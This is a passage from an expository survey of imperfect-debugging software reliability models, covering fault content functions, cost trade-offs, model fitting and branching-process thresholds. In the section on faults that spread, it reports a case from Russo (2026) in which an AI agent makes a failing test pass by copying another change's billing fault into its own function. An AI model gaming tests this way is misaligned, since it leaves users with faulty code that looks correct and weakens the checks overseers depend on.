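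Removing one fault during testing takes one successful repair and an average of (1 − p)/p failed ones, so the average cost is 200 + 110(1 − p)/p dollars, or $247 at p = 0.7 and $212 at p = 0.9. Better repair lowers the average cost per fault, but Kapur and colleagues also assume that an hour of testing costs 5/(1 − p) dollars, which rises with p. The next table divides their totals for a release at 67.7 hours into repair and testing costs, rounded to the nearest dollar.

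| Chance that a repair succeeds, p | Cost of repairs | Cost of testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | $35,909 | $1,128 | $37,037 |
| 0.80 | $32,653 | $1,693 | $34,345 |
| 0.85 | $31,396 | $2,257 | $33,653 |
| 0.90 | $30,308 | $3,385 | $33,693 |
| 0.95 | $29,353 | $6,771 | $36,123 |
| 1 | $28,504 | No limit | No limit |

The cost of repairs falls because of the reliability model and the repair prices. The total cost rises once p exceeds 0.9 only because of the assumed price of testing. If an hour of testing cost $5 at every value of p, perfect repair would be the cheapest option.

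Kapur and colleagues chose the price 5/(1 − p) because it increases with p and grows without bound as p approaches 1, and they call it "simple, but reasonable". Other functions also meet these two conditions, including 5/√(1 − p). With that price, the cheapest p for a release at 67.7 hours rises from about 0.875 to about 0.955. A manager therefore cannot use the example to decide how good repairs should be without knowing what better repairs cost.

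When Kapur and colleagues choose the release time and p together, the minimum cost is $33,365, at 56.3 hours and p = 0.89. They compare this with $37,931 for Xie and Yang's cost model and attribute the difference to the separate repair prices. But the two figures are based on different prices for testing. They state a basic price of $10 an hour, which fits the release time they give for Xie and Yang's model, 55.2 hours, but their own result follows only from $5. With $5 in both models, charging $200 for every repair during testing gives a minimum of about $34,700 at p = 0.92, so the separate prices save about $1,300 rather than $4,600.

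Kapur and colleagues argue that analysts should estimate p from failure data instead of choosing it to minimise cost. They do so in their final example, which uses the combined model with k = 0.986 and requires an 85% chance of running without failure for a set period after release. They calculate that the team should test for 38.4 hours, at a total cost of $55,236. The price of testing is now 10/(1 − k), which raises the basic $10 an hour to about $708 because the data suggest that the team's repairs are already almost perfect. Testing accounts for about $27,200 of the total, compared with $384 at the basic price.

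## Yamada, Pham and fault content that grows with time, 1992 to 2026

Ohba and Chou assumed that only repairs introduce new faults, and that the average number per repair is constant. From 1992, Yamada, Pham and others also tried models in which new faults appear as time passes. These models use a fault content function a(t), which is the number of faults at the start plus all faults introduced up to time t, including any since removed. Whether a model predicts that the program will eventually stop failing depends largely on the choice of a(t).

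### The common equation

Let b(t) be the rate at which each remaining fault causes a failure, which may now change during testing. The expected number of failures satisfies

m′ = b(t)[a(t) − m(t)], with m(0) = 0.

Subtracting m(t) from a(t) assumes that each repair removes its target fault, so p = 1. The expected fault stock is then r(t) = a(t) − m(t), and it changes at the rate

r′ = a′(t) − b(t)r.

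New faults enter the program at the rate a′(t), and repairs remove faults at the rate b(t)r, where r is the number of faults remaining. If new faults enter at a steady rate and b(t) approaches a constant b, r levels off where the two rates are equal, and failures then continue at the rate at which new faults enter.

### Two models by Yamada, Tokuno and Osaki

In 1992 Yamada, Tokuno and Osaki published two models with a constant detection rate b. In the first, fault content grows exponentially, a(t) = ae^(αt), where α is a growth rate per hour. The stock then satisfies r′ = αae^(αt) − br. Starting from r(0) = a, the solution is

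r(t) = [a/(α + b)](αe^(αt) + be^(−bt)),

and subtracting it from a(t) gives

m(t) = [ab/(α + b)](e^(αt) − e^(−bt)).

The term e^(−bt) represents the removal of the original faults, and the term e^(αt) eventually outgrows it. With a = 100, b = 0.02 and α = 0.002 per hour, the number of remaining faults falls to about 15 after 209 hours, so a manager who saw only the first 200 hours would see steady improvement. The number then rises, returning to 100 after about 1,200 hours and doubling every 347 hours from then on.

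In the second model fault content grows in a straight line, a(t) = a(1 + αt). New faults arrive at the constant rate αa, so r′ = αa − br. The solution is

r(t) = αa/b + (a − αa/b)e^(−bt),

and therefore

m(t) = a(1 − α/b)(1 − e^(−bt)) + αat.

The number of remaining faults settles at αa/b, and failures continue indefinitely at the rate αa. With the same numbers as before, the program gains one new fault every five hours.

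| Hours of testing | Faults added so far | Expected failures so far | Expected faults remaining | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 20 | 97.8 | 22.2 | 0.44 |
| 200 | 40 | 128.4 | 11.6 | 0.23 |
| 500 | 100 | 190.0 | 10.0 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 290.0 | 10.0 | 0.20 |

Most of the benefit of testing comes in the first 200 hours. The chance of ten hours without a failure never rises above e^(−2), or about 14%, whereas in the Goel–Okumoto model it is 72% after 200 hours. Reducing the intensity to one failure every three hours takes 130 hours of testing instead of 90. No amount of testing will reduce it below one failure every five hours.

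The stock falls only if α is less than b. If α equals b, it stays at 100, and if α is larger, it rises from the start towards αa/b.

### An S-shaped detection rate

Pham, Nordmann and Zhang (1999), in *A general imperfect-software-debugging model with S-shaped fault-detection rate*, kept the straight-line fault content but let testers become better at finding faults. Their detection rate is

b(t) = b/(1 + se^(−bt)),

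where s is a positive constant (they write β, which here means the number of new faults per repair). The rate starts at b/(1 + s) and climbs to b along an S-shaped curve.

If M(t) is the solution with constant rate b, then M(t)/(1 + se^(−bt)) is the solution with the S-shaped rate, whatever the fault content function. Pham, Nordmann and Zhang's model is therefore Yamada's second model divided by 1 + se^(−bt). The divisor tends to 1, so both models have the same long-run behaviour, with αa/b faults remaining and αa failures an hour.

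With s = 4 in the running example, each fault at first causes failures at a rate of 0.004 an hour instead of 0.02. The program fails 63 times in the first 100 hours instead of 98, and 57 faults remain instead of 22. By 500 hours both versions have about ten faults left. If s were above 9, new faults would at first arrive faster than testers found existing ones, and the number remaining would rise before it fell.

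The S-shape is meant to represent learning, but Pham and colleagues cite work suggesting that testers may learn very little in industrial projects with limited resources. Detection can also speed up because of a change in testing strategy, the order of the tests or the structure of the code, so a rising b(t) does not show that testers learned.

### Fault content that levels off

In a 1997 model by Pham and Zhang, the program gains new faults ever more slowly. Let a be the initial number of faults and c the number that programmers eventually add (Pham and Zhang use the two letters the other way round). Then

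a(t) = a + c(1 − e^(−αt)).

With a constant detection rate the stock satisfies r′ = cαe^(−αt) − br. Both the inflow and the original stock die away, so r(t) goes to zero and the total number of failures is a + c. For α different from b, the full solution is

m(t) = (a + c)(1 − e^(−bt)) − [cb/(b − α)](e^(−αt) − e^(−bt)).

Pham and Zhang also use the S-shaped detection rate, which again only divides m(t) by 1 + se^(−bt) and leaves the limit unchanged.

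A falling inflow of new faults suits a team that becomes more careful. In *An imperfect software debugging model considering log-logistic distribution fault content function*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2015) object that most models allow only a constant or steadily falling rate of fault introduction per fault. They replace the exponential curve with one based on the log-logistic distribution, whose slope can rise and then fall. This could describe a project in which programmers make their riskiest repairs in the middle of testing.

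### New faults and failed repairs together

Zhang, Teng and Pham (2003), in *Considering fault removal efficiency in software reliability assessment*, returned to new faults that depend on the number of repairs, and dropped the assumption that every repair removes its target. Of m(t) expected failures, only pm(t) lead to a removal, and each repair adds β new faults on average. Thus

m′ = b(t)[a(t) − pm], with a(t) = a + βm.

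Putting the second equation into the first gives m′ = b(t)(a − km), with k = p − β as before. The solution is the curve from the previous section, with the area B(t) under b(t) up to time t in place of bt:

m(t) = (a/k)(1 − e^(−kB(t))).

Zhang, Teng and Pham use an S-shaped b(t), so B(t) grows without limit. If β is below p, the program fails a/(p − β) times in total and the number of remaining faults goes to zero.

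Kapur, Pham and colleagues (2011) generalised this approach in *A Unified Approach for Developing Software Reliability Growth Models* so that a modeller can choose the detection curve freely. Fault content stays the same when a repair leaves the original fault in place and grows when the repair replaces it with another, but both cases can produce the same failure curve.

The next table gives the long-run behaviour of each model, assuming that all the constants are positive.

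| Model | Fault content a(t) | Failures in the long run | Fault stock in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel–Okumoto | a | Total of a | 0 |
| Yamada, exponential | ae^(αt) | Grow exponentially | Grows exponentially |
| Yamada, linear | a(1 + αt) | Continue at αa per hour | αa/b |
| Pham–Nordmann–Zhang | a(1 + αt) | Continue at αa per hour | αa/b |
| Pham–Zhang | a + c(1 − e^(−αt)) | Total of a + c | 0 |
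| Zhang–Teng–Pham, β < p | a + βm(t) | Total of a/(p − β) | 0 |

These differences take a long time to appear. Suppose four programs each start with 100 faults, have a constant detection rate of b = 0.02, and at first gain 0.2 new faults an hour. The three models that make fault content a function of time then have α = 0.002, with c = 100 in the Pham–Zhang model. The model that adds new faults per repair has β = 0.1 with p = 1.

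| How new faults arise | Failures in first 100 hours | Failures in first 1,000 hours | Faults left after 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth with time | 98.7 | 672 | 67.2 |
| Linear growth with time | 97.8 | 290 | 10.0 |
| Growth that levels off | 97.0 | 185 | 1.5 |
| Constant number per repair | 92.7 | 111 | 0.0 |

After 100 hours, the expected failure counts differ by at most six, while the standard deviation of a Poisson count of this size is about ten. An analyst could not tell from the total which program would eventually stop failing.

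### How well the models fit

In *A testing-coverage software reliability model considering fault removal efficiency and error generation*, Li and Pham (2017) fitted twelve models to three published records of software faults. Testers found 481 faults in 111 days in a monitor and control system, 100 in 20 weeks in a Tandem Computers product, and 328 in 19 weeks in a database application.

One of the twelve is Li and Pham's own model. It has the same p and β as Zhang, Teng and Pham's, but derives the detection rate from test coverage C(t), the share of the code that tests have run by time t. The detection rate is proportional to C′/(1 − C), the rate at which tests reach new code divided by the share of code they have not yet reached.

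They ranked the models by several measures, including the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the mean squared error between the curve and the running total of faults. The AIC is −2 ln L + 2N, where L is the likelihood of the record under the fitted model and N is the number of parameters. Lower values are better, and an extra parameter lowers the AIC only if it raises ln L by more than 1. The table gives the AIC for eight of the models. The inflection S-shaped model combines perfect debugging with the S-shaped detection rate.

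| Model | Parameters | Control system | Tandem | Database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel–Okumoto | 2 | 723.8 | 89.7 | 220.8 |
| Inflection S-shaped | 3 | 641.9 | 89.1 | 205.0 |
| Yamada, exponential | 3 | 725.8 | 91.7 | 222.8 |
| Yamada, linear | 3 | 725.8 | 91.7 | 222.8 |
| Kapur and colleagues (2011) | 4 | 662.8 | 95.3 | 215.9 |
| Pham–Zhang | 5 | 645.9 | 93.1 | 209.0 |
| Zhang–Teng–Pham | 6 | 647.6 | 91.3 | 204.7 |
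| Li and Pham | 7 | 647.3 | 90.4 | 203.3 |

Li and Pham's model has the lowest mean squared error on all three records, but it has the lowest AIC only on the database record. On the other two, the inflection S-shaped model, in which repairs never add a fault, has the lowest AIC.

In both Yamada models, the estimate of α is zero, to within rounding, on every record. The fitted curves are therefore Goel–Okumoto curves, and the AIC is exactly 2 points higher because of the penalty for the unused parameter. The Pham–Zhang model adds at most one fault, so it reduces to the inflection S-shaped model, with an AIC about 4 points higher because of its two extra parameters. Letting new faults arrive with time therefore did not improve the fit on these records. The Pham–Zhang model ranks above Goel–Okumoto on two of them only because of its S-shaped detection rate.

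The repairs may have added faults even though the estimate of α is zero. A positive α makes the curve flatten more slowly, but these records flatten quickly. Testers of the control system, for example, found only six faults in the last 23 days. If every tenth repair had added a fault, the Goel–Okumoto curve could still have fitted, with a larger a and a smaller b.

In the refitted Zhang–Teng–Pham model, the maximum likelihood estimates of β are 0.24 for the control system, 0.055 for Tandem and 0.018 for the database. The control system estimate depends heavily on the fitting method, so these values may not measure how often programmers added faults. Least squares gives 0.39 instead of 0.24, and 115 initial faults instead of 300. The two fits nearly agree only on the total number of failures, a/(p − β), which is 506 in one and 482 in the other.

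Li and Pham's own model has the same weakness. For the control system, one estimation method gives 408 initial faults and 0.23 new faults per repair, and the other gives 108 and 0.45. Two of the seven parameters are redundant, because a, p, β and the constant in the detection rate affect the curve only through two combinations. Removing two parameters would leave the curve unchanged and lower the AIC by 4, which would put the model first on the Tandem record as well. The model therefore describes the curve better than its AIC indicates, but it is a poor guide to the quality of repairs. Wood, who applied reliability models to several Tandem releases, judged models by their forecasts and by whether their parameters stayed stable.

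The ranking also depends partly on how well the fitting software worked. The inflection S-shaped model is a special case of the Zhang–Teng–Pham model, so the larger model's best least-squares fit cannot have a larger sum of squared errors than the special case's. Yet for the control system, Li and Pham report a mean squared error of 477 for the larger model and 300 for the special case. The extra parameters could raise the mean squared error to about 309 at most, so the software must have missed the larger model's best fit.

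Li and Pham also use their model to estimate how many faults remain. For the control system, they add 408 initial faults and 111 introduced ones, subtract the 481 detected, and get 38. But in their fitted model only 64% of repairs succeed, so programmers removed about 310 of the detected faults. Subtracting only the removed faults, as in the model's equation a(t) − pm(t), leaves about 209. The same correction raises their estimate for Tandem from 10 to 28 and for the database from 464 to 595.

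To test forecasting, they fitted the models to the first 80%, 90% and 95% of the three records and compared the forecasts with the rest. Their own model had the smallest errors each time. But the withheld parts contain six, zero and three new faults, so the test mainly shows which curves had already flattened.

Using more measures of fit does not always add evidence. AL-Saati (2020), in *Selecting Best Software Reliability Growth Models*, lists twelve and combines several into one ranking. Three of these, the sum of squared errors, R² and the Theil statistic, always rank models in the same order on the same data, because each depends only on the squared errors. Running totals are a further problem because each includes all earlier ones. Huynh points out that they are not independent observations and fits the counts for separate intervals instead.

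Huynh also gives an example of a model that fits the data well but may be a poor guide to the long run. An S-shaped model fitted to 30 failures from the first 14 days of an IBM project predicts 19 failures in the next week, close to the 16 that occurred. The same curve predicts about 99 failures in total, but it only begins to bend towards that limit on day 14.6. The data used for the fit therefore contained no sign of the levelling off on which the total depends.

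### Faults that arrive without a repair

A fault content function that depends only on time adds faults even when nobody changes the program. In the linear example, if the program runs for 50 hours without a failure, the model adds ten faults even though the programmers had nothing to repair and did not change the code.

The mismatch grows as testing continues. The model's implied number of new faults per repair is the rate of new faults, a′(t), divided by the rate of repairs, m′(t). In the linear example, this ratio is 0.1 at the start, 0.45 after 100 hours and 0.86 after 200, and it approaches 1. It rises because repairs become rarer while new faults arrive at the same rate, not because the model assumes that programmers become less careful. The ratio approaches 1.1 in the exponential example and 0.9 in the Pham–Zhang example.

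Failures never stop in Yamada's second model because it adds faults as time passes rather than with each repair. If a team instead added one fault in every ten repairs, failures would eventually stop.

One defence is that programmers often work at a steady pace. If they have a long queue of reported failures, they may make the same number of repairs each week and so add new faults at a roughly constant rate. But this defence applies only while the queue lasts, and it conflicts with the equation, which assumes that each failure is repaired immediately.

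A better defence of the linear model is that programmers write new code while testing continues. If they add 20 lines an hour, with one fault per 100 lines, the program gains 0.2 faults an hour however few repairs they make. The model then describes the program well, and the program will keep failing for as long as development continues. But α now measures the pace of development and the quality of new code, so an analyst who takes it as a measure of faulty repairs will blame repairs for faults that came from new code.

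### Van Pul's model of changes

Van Pul makes the number of new faults depend on the size of each change rather than on time. After failure i, programmers remove one fault and change Kᵢ lines of code, including any new code they add at the same time. The number of faults this change introduces has a Poisson distribution with mean δKᵢ, where δ is the expected number of faults per changed line. The original program counts as the first change, of size K₀, so it starts with δK₀ faults on average.

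Each fault causes failures at rate b. If the analyst knows the failure times Tᵢ and the sizes of the changes, but not the number of faults in them, the failure intensity is

λ(t) = δb ΣKᵢe^(−b(t − Tᵢ)),

where the sum covers all changes made before time t and T₀ = 0. Each change starts its own Goel–Okumoto curve, and the intensity is the sum of their slopes. If nobody changes the program, no new term enters the sum.

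A program of 10,000 lines with δ = 0.01 and b = 0.02 per hour starts with 100 expected faults. After 100 hours, the original code contributes 0.27 failures an hour. If programmers then add a module of 1,000 lines, they add ten expected faults, and the intensity immediately rises by 0.2 failures an hour. A repair that changes ten lines adds only 0.1 expected faults.

The model also gives the size at which a repair adds as many faults as it removes. Each repair removes one fault and adds δK on average, so the net removal is k = 1 − δK. With one fault per 100 lines, a repair that changes fewer than 100 lines reduces the expected number of remaining faults, while a larger one increases it. If every repair changes the same number of lines, β equals δK, and the expected total number of failures is the same as in Ohba and Chou's model.

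A fault may also become visible only after programmers repair another fault that was hiding it. Van Pul suggests counting such a fault as new, so that β covers faults that repairs reveal as well as faults that repairs add. Van Pul also proposes a regression in which the expected number of new faults depends on code complexity and other measures as well as size.

Testing these ideas requires data that many projects do not keep. In a study at Philips Medical Systems, van Pul wanted to record the number of lines in each change and the hours spent on each repair. The team did not collect these figures, because doing so was too difficult in practice or the results would have been too subjective. The model has a sound way of estimating its parameters, but the study therefore could not test its main assumption, that the number of new faults is proportional to the size of a change.

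### Models of 2025 and 2026

Researchers still publish both kinds of model. Liao, Chiang and Liao (2025), in *Imperfect Debugging Software Reliability Model with Exponential and Linear Characteristics*, combine exponential and linear terms in the fault content function and let the detection rate vary. They report that their models predict more accurately than existing models. If the linear term keeps rising, however, failures never stop in their models, as in Yamada's.

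Two papers from spring 2026 add uncertainty about the software's operating environment. *Software reliability growth modeling integrating imperfect debugging, learning effects* (2026) combines this uncertainty with learning effects. *Modeling software reliability growth under testing coverage, fault removal efficiency* (2026) combines it with testing coverage and fault removal efficiency, which Li and Pham had already joined in one model.

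*Multi release software reliability modelling incorporating fault generation in detection process*, from July 2025, deals more directly with where faults come from. It follows a program through successive releases, each of which starts with the faults left over from the last one plus those that programmers add when they extend its features. Separating these two sources makes the new-code defence explicit, because the model no longer has to count faults from new features as faults introduced by repairs.

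*Imperfect Debugging SRGM with FDP–FCP* (2026) models fault detection and correction separately. Programmers correct simple faults at once, while complex ones wait in a queue. The team works faster as the queue grows. Each detected fault leads to a new one with probability α, so the expected number detected levels off at a/(1 − α). The detection and correction rates can also change once, for example when more testers join.

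The model has eight parameters and was tested on three old records of 136, 137 and 147 failures. The first is the command and control record that Kapur and colleagues used in 2008. The paper reports a better fit than six earlier models, and accurate forecasts of the last 30% of the first record from the first 70%. This is a harder test than Li and Pham's because it forecasts a larger share of the record.

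In their worked example, a program starts with 300 faults, 40% of detected faults are simple, and one detected fault in twenty leads to a new one. The company requires a 95% chance of ten days without failure, which the model predicts after 119.5 days of testing. Setting α to zero in the same equations shortens testing by less than two days. The queue of faults awaiting correction has a much larger effect, because the reliability formula counts each one as a future failure.

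This model only partly resolves the objection that new faults should not depend on time alone. It adds them when testers detect existing faults, which is still before anyone has attempted a repair. If programmers repaired none of the detected faults, the model would still add five new faults for every hundred that testers found.

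## When a finite fault stock behaves like an infinite one

Yamada's linear model predicts endless failures because it adds faults whether or not anyone makes a repair. If new faults come only from repairs, the outcome depends on k, the net number of faults removed per repair. A program that starts with finitely many faults can still fail forever if k is zero or negative. It can also appear to fail forever when k is positive, if the observation period is short or programmers keep adding code.

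### The threshold at k = 0

The equation m′ = b(a − km) gives a failure intensity of abe^(−kbt) for every value of k. The intensity falls to zero if k is positive, stays at ab if k is zero, and grows without limit if k is negative. The table uses a = 100 and b = 0.02 per hour.

| Net removal per repair, k | Expected total failures | Change in failure intensity | Hours until one fault is left on average |
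|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Halves every 35 hours | 230 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | Halves every 347 hours | 2,303 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | Halves every 3,466 hours | 23,026 |
| 0 | No limit | None | Never |
| −0.01 | No limit | Doubles every 3,466 hours | Never |

The expected total number of failures becomes infinite when k falls to 0, but the number in any limited period changes only gradually. Over a year of continuous running, the program fails about 16,100 times if k = 0.001, 17,500 times if k = 0 and 19,100 times if k = −0.001. Only the program with k = 0.001 has a finite expected total, which is 100,000.

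In *Incorporating Fault Debugging Activities Into Software Reliability Models*, Gokhale, Lyu and Trivedi (2006) simulated repairs at a constant rate of 0.1 per unit of time, starting with 34 detected faults awaiting repair. As in Kremer's process, each repair lowered the number of faults by one, left it unchanged or raised it by one. They found that beyond a certain combination of the probabilities of these outcomes, the number of faults may grow. This threshold can be calculated without a simulation. Each repair lowers the expected number of faults by k, so the expected number changes by −0.1k per unit of time and grows when k is below zero.

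Some infinite-failure models assume that k is exactly zero. Li (2023), in *A Study on Markov Process Modeling for Software Reliability Assessment*, justifies them by imperfect debugging and borrows the idea of minimal repair from machine maintenance. A minimal repair gets a system running again but leaves it as likely to fail as it was just before the failure. If F(t) is the probability that the first failure happens by time t, then

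m(t) = −ln(1 − F(t)).

When the time to the first failure has an exponential distribution with rate λ, 1 − F(t) = e^(−λt) and m(t) = λt, so the failure rate is constant. With a Pareto distribution, 1 − F(t) = (c/(t + c))ˢ for positive constants c and s, and m(t) = s ln(1 + t/c), which is the curve of Musa and Okumoto's logarithmic model. The failure rate then falls over time only because of the assumed distribution, since no repair improves the program. A falling rate in such a model is therefore not evidence that repairs work.

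Li also points out that the mean time between failures is infinite in every finite-failure NHPP, because there is always some chance that no further failure will occur. With k = 0.1, the example program initially fails about every half hour, and the chance that it never fails is only e^(−1,000), but this is enough to make the mean waiting time infinite. At k = 0, the mean is half an hour. A manager should therefore ask for the probability of running without failure for a stated period, which barely differs between the two programs at the start.

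### Close to the threshold

When kbT is small, a program tested for T hours has an expected number of failures of about

m(T) ≈ abT(1 − kbT/2).

The first factor, abT, is the expected number of failures if the rate stayed constant, and kbT/2 is the fraction by which repairs reduce it. Suppose a = 100, b = 0.02, p = 1 and β = 0.9, so that k = 0.1. In 50 hours, kbT is 0.1 and the program fails about 95 times on average. With infinitely many faults and the same initial rate, it would average 100 failures. A Poisson count of this size has a standard deviation of about ten, so the difference of five is too small to detect from one such count.

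An analyst who does not know the initial rate could compare the first half of the test with the second. The expected difference between the halves reaches two standard deviations after about 215 hours. By then the program has failed about 349 times, 193 in the first half and 156 in the second. Before that point, the failure counts give little evidence that repairs are slowly lowering the failure rate.

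A program with 1,000 faults, perfect repair and a failure rate of 0.002 per fault has the same expected failure curve. Jones and Gregory (1994), in *Infinite-failure models for a finite world*, simulated testing and field use to see when infinite-failure models are appropriate. Earlier writers had associated these models with weak repair or very uneven use. Jones and Gregory found that they also suit programs with perfect or nearly perfect repair, provided usage is uniform across most of the system. A good fit to an infinite-failure model is therefore not evidence that repairs were bad.

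### A steady inflow of new code

Graves, Karr and colleagues, in *Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History*, assume that changes continually add new faults to a system. To see the effect, suppose that new code brings g faults an hour, on top of those that repairs add. The expected stock E then satisfies

E′ = g − kbE.

For positive k, the stock settles at E = g/(kb), where the two terms are equal. Each remaining fault causes failures at rate b, so failures continue at g/k an hour. Yamada's linear model is the case k = 1. With g = 0.2 and b = 0.02, the stock settles at 10/k faults and failures continue at 0.2/k an hour.

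| Net removal per repair, k | Faults in the program | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 2 |

At k = 0.1, a program that starts with 100 faults stays at 100 and keeps failing twice an hour. Its expected number of failures is the same as if nobody added any code and no repair reduced the number of faults.

A program can keep failing indefinitely even when its stock of faults is very small. If new code adds one fault every 50 hours and every repair is perfect, the program contains one fault on average. If those faults also arrive at random, the program has a 37% chance of being fault-free at any given moment. It still fails every 50 hours on average for as long as development continues.

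Limited staffing raises the threshold. A team that can make c repairs an hour keeps up only while g/k is less than c. With g = 0.2 and c = 0.4, the backlog of unrepaired faults grows whenever k is below 0.5, even though each repair removes more faults than it adds.

*Security Fix Dynamics* (Beale, 2026) makes a similar calculation for the Linux kernel. Before 2026, each hundred fixes needed about nine follow-up fixes within five years. If every follow-up repairs one fault that the original fix left or created, k is about 0.91. The true value may be lower, because some faults take longer than five years to find and the records miss some follow-ups.

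In 2026, as AI tools came into wide use, programmers began fixing kernel code more than six months old more often, and by the third quarter the rate had about tripled. Beale calculates that if this lasted and the supply of undiscovered faults did not run down, each hundred fixes would need 17 follow-ups instead of nine, and total repair work would be two and a half times its earlier level. Follow-ups would sustain themselves, with one per fix, only if old code needed fixes at 20 to 25 times the earlier rate. At ten times the earlier rate, total repair work would already have grown elevenfold.

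Waiting times would grow faster than the workload. In Beale's illustration, a team goes from being busy 30% of the time to 75%, and the average wait for a repair rises sevenfold. Beale did not measure how busy kernel programmers are, so the illustration shows only how a queue behaves. Still, a team can be overwhelmed long before k reaches zero.

### What chance adds

All these results concern averages. A real program has a whole number of faults, and if that number happens to reach zero, there are no more repairs to add new ones. Whether this happens depends on how the number of new faults varies from one repair to the next.

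One way to study it is to treat each original fault as the ancestor of a line. Its repair may create new faults, their repairs may create others, and so on. Mathematicians call this a branching process. Suppose that every repair removes its target fault and that the number of new faults has a Poisson distribution with mean β. Each fault then causes exactly one failure, so the total number of failures in a line is the number of faults S that ever belong to it:

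S = 1 + S₁ + S₂ + … + S_K,

where K is the number of faults created by the first repair and each Sᵢ is the size of a new line. The mean of S is 1/(1 − β). Its variance V has two sources, the varying sizes of the new lines and the varying number of them. These contribute βV and β/(1 − β)², so V = βV + β/(1 − β)², and therefore

V = β/(1 − β)³.

With β = 0.9, one line produces a mean of 10 failures, with a standard deviation of 30. A program with exactly 100 original faults produces a mean of 1,000 failures, with a standard deviation of 300. The table compares the branching process with the NHPP.

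| New faults per repair, β | Mean total failures | Standard deviation, branching process | Standard deviation, NHPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 111 | 3.7 | 10.5 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 20 | 14.1 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 300 | 32 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 9,950 | 100 |

The NHPP overstates the variation when β is below 0.38, because it lets the initial number of faults vary while the branching calculation fixes it at 100. If the initial number has a Poisson distribution in both models, the standard deviation in the branching process is 1/(1 − β) times that in the NHPP. At β = 0.9, the branching process has a standard deviation of 316.

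At β = 0.9, 41% of lines end with the first repair and the median line has only two faults, but a few very long lines raise the mean to ten. For the whole program, about 95% of totals lie between 540 and 1,700, compared with a range of 940 to 1,060 under the NHPP. An engineer who uses an NHPP to plan for 1,060 failures may face several hundred more.

In a nonhomogeneous Poisson process (NHPP), failure intensity depends only on time, so the model does not capture how extra faults from unlucky repairs in one week raise the failure rate in the next. The variance of the failure count must also equal its mean, and Li sees no apparent empirical reason for this. Even a perfect estimate of the mean, m(t), would leave the variance wrong.

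The number of faults added by real repairs may vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts. A Poisson count with mean μ has a variance of μ, but Beale found that the number of follow-ups to kernel fixes has a variance of about μ + 2.6μ². If the same relation held at β = 0.9, which is well outside the range of the kernel data, the standard deviation of the program's total would be about 550 instead of 300.

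### Whether the last fault ever goes

Let x be the probability that a line eventually dies out. If the first repair creates j faults, all j of their lines must die out too, which has probability xʲ. Averaging over the possible values of j gives

x = e^(β(x − 1))

for a Poisson number of new faults. Corral and Font-Clos (2012), in *Criticality and self-organization in branching processes*, derive the general form of this equation in a study of earthquakes. One solution is always x = 1. If β is 1 or less, it is the only solution between 0 and 1, so every line dies out. If β is above 1, there is a smaller solution, which is the correct probability. The mathematician Henry Watson, who studied the extinction of families in the 1870s, overlooked this and wrongly concluded that every family must die out.

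At β = 1, a program with 100 faults is certain to become fault-free eventually, but its expected number of failures is infinite. About half of such programs fail fewer than 22,000 times, while about 8% fail more than a million times. The mean is infinite because rare programs fail an extremely large number of times.

The expected stock at β = 1 stays at 100 forever, but this average is also misleading about any one program. With b = 0.02, half of the programs have no faults left after about 14,500 hours (20 months of continuous running), and the other half have 200 on average.

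At β = 1, a program is certain to become fault-free only if the number of faults added varies between repairs. If each repair removes one fault and adds exactly one, the number of faults never changes and failures continue forever. This program still has the same k and expected failure curve as the one that is certain to become fault-free.

Above the threshold, a program's chance of becoming fault-free depends on its initial number of faults. At β = 1.1, the line of a single fault dies out with probability 0.82. The probability that all the lines die out is 0.14 for a program with ten faults and about four in a billion for a program with 100. At β = 1.01, closer to the threshold, a program with 100 faults has a 14% chance of becoming fault-free, although its average failure intensity rises without limit.

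The same calculation covers incomplete repairs if the surviving fault is counted among those the repair leaves behind. A repair then leaves behind an average of (1 − p) + β = 1 − k faults, and this average replaces β in the threshold. Extinction is certain if k is positive, and also if k = 0 as long as the number of faults left behind varies.

Challet and Le Du's *Microscopic Model of Software Bug Dynamics* describes a different way for chance to clear a program. It divides the program into parts, each made up of subparts. When a user reports a part, a programmer reviews every subpart in it, with one probability of fixing each faulty subpart and another of breaking each working one. Suppose the programmer fixes 90% of faulty subparts and breaks 10% of working ones. Each subpart then has a 10% chance of being faulty after the review, whatever its state before. In a part with 20 subparts, two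 are faulty on average after every review, but there is a 12% chance that none is. Once that happens, users have nothing to report and the part stays correct. If the programmer applies every change, clearing the part takes about eight reviews on average. Doubling the part to 40 subparts raises that to about 68.

Challet and Le Du add that if users sometimes report problems that do not exist, programmers will review correct parts of the program and break them, so even a fault-free program will acquire faults.

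Challet and Le Du also applied the model to the growth of Linux, assuming that all new parts start full of faults and that programmers fix 80% of the faulty subparts they review. If programmers break 5% of the working subparts they review, the number of faults per part falls despite the growth. If they break 15%, the number sometimes rises sharply. In the model, a part with 20 subparts that is reviewed repeatedly is fault-free about 30% of the time at the 5% rate and 3% of the time at the 15% rate. Challet and Le Du infer from Linux's stability that its programmers have at least a certain level of skill. They assumed the repair probabilities rather than measuring them, so the result is a threshold in the model, not an estimate of how often Linux programmers broke working code.

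### Faults that spread before anyone repairs them

A fault can also multiply without a repair if programmers build new code around it. *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (Russo, 2026) describes a billing program in which one change wrongly leaves out the last day of a period. An AI agent working on a second change gets a failing test and makes it pass by leaving out the last day in its own function too. Undoing the first change leaves the second fault in place.

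Suppose each fault produces c copies an hour in this way. Then E′ = (c − kb)E, and the stock falls only if k is greater than c/b. With b = 0.02 and c = 0.005, k must be above 0.25. Faults that rarely cause failures are especially dangerous because they have longer to spread before anyone notices them.

Russo's own threshold applies to changes that are open at the same time and modify a common file. If a faulty change typically exposes 20 others, the fault keeps spreading when its chance of passing to each one is above 5%. Russo examined 33,105 changes by AI agents in 2,731 software projects. Thirteen projects with thresholds below 5% contained 42.5% of the changes. The records measure how many opportunities faults had to spread, but not how often they spread.

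### Assuming infinitely many faults

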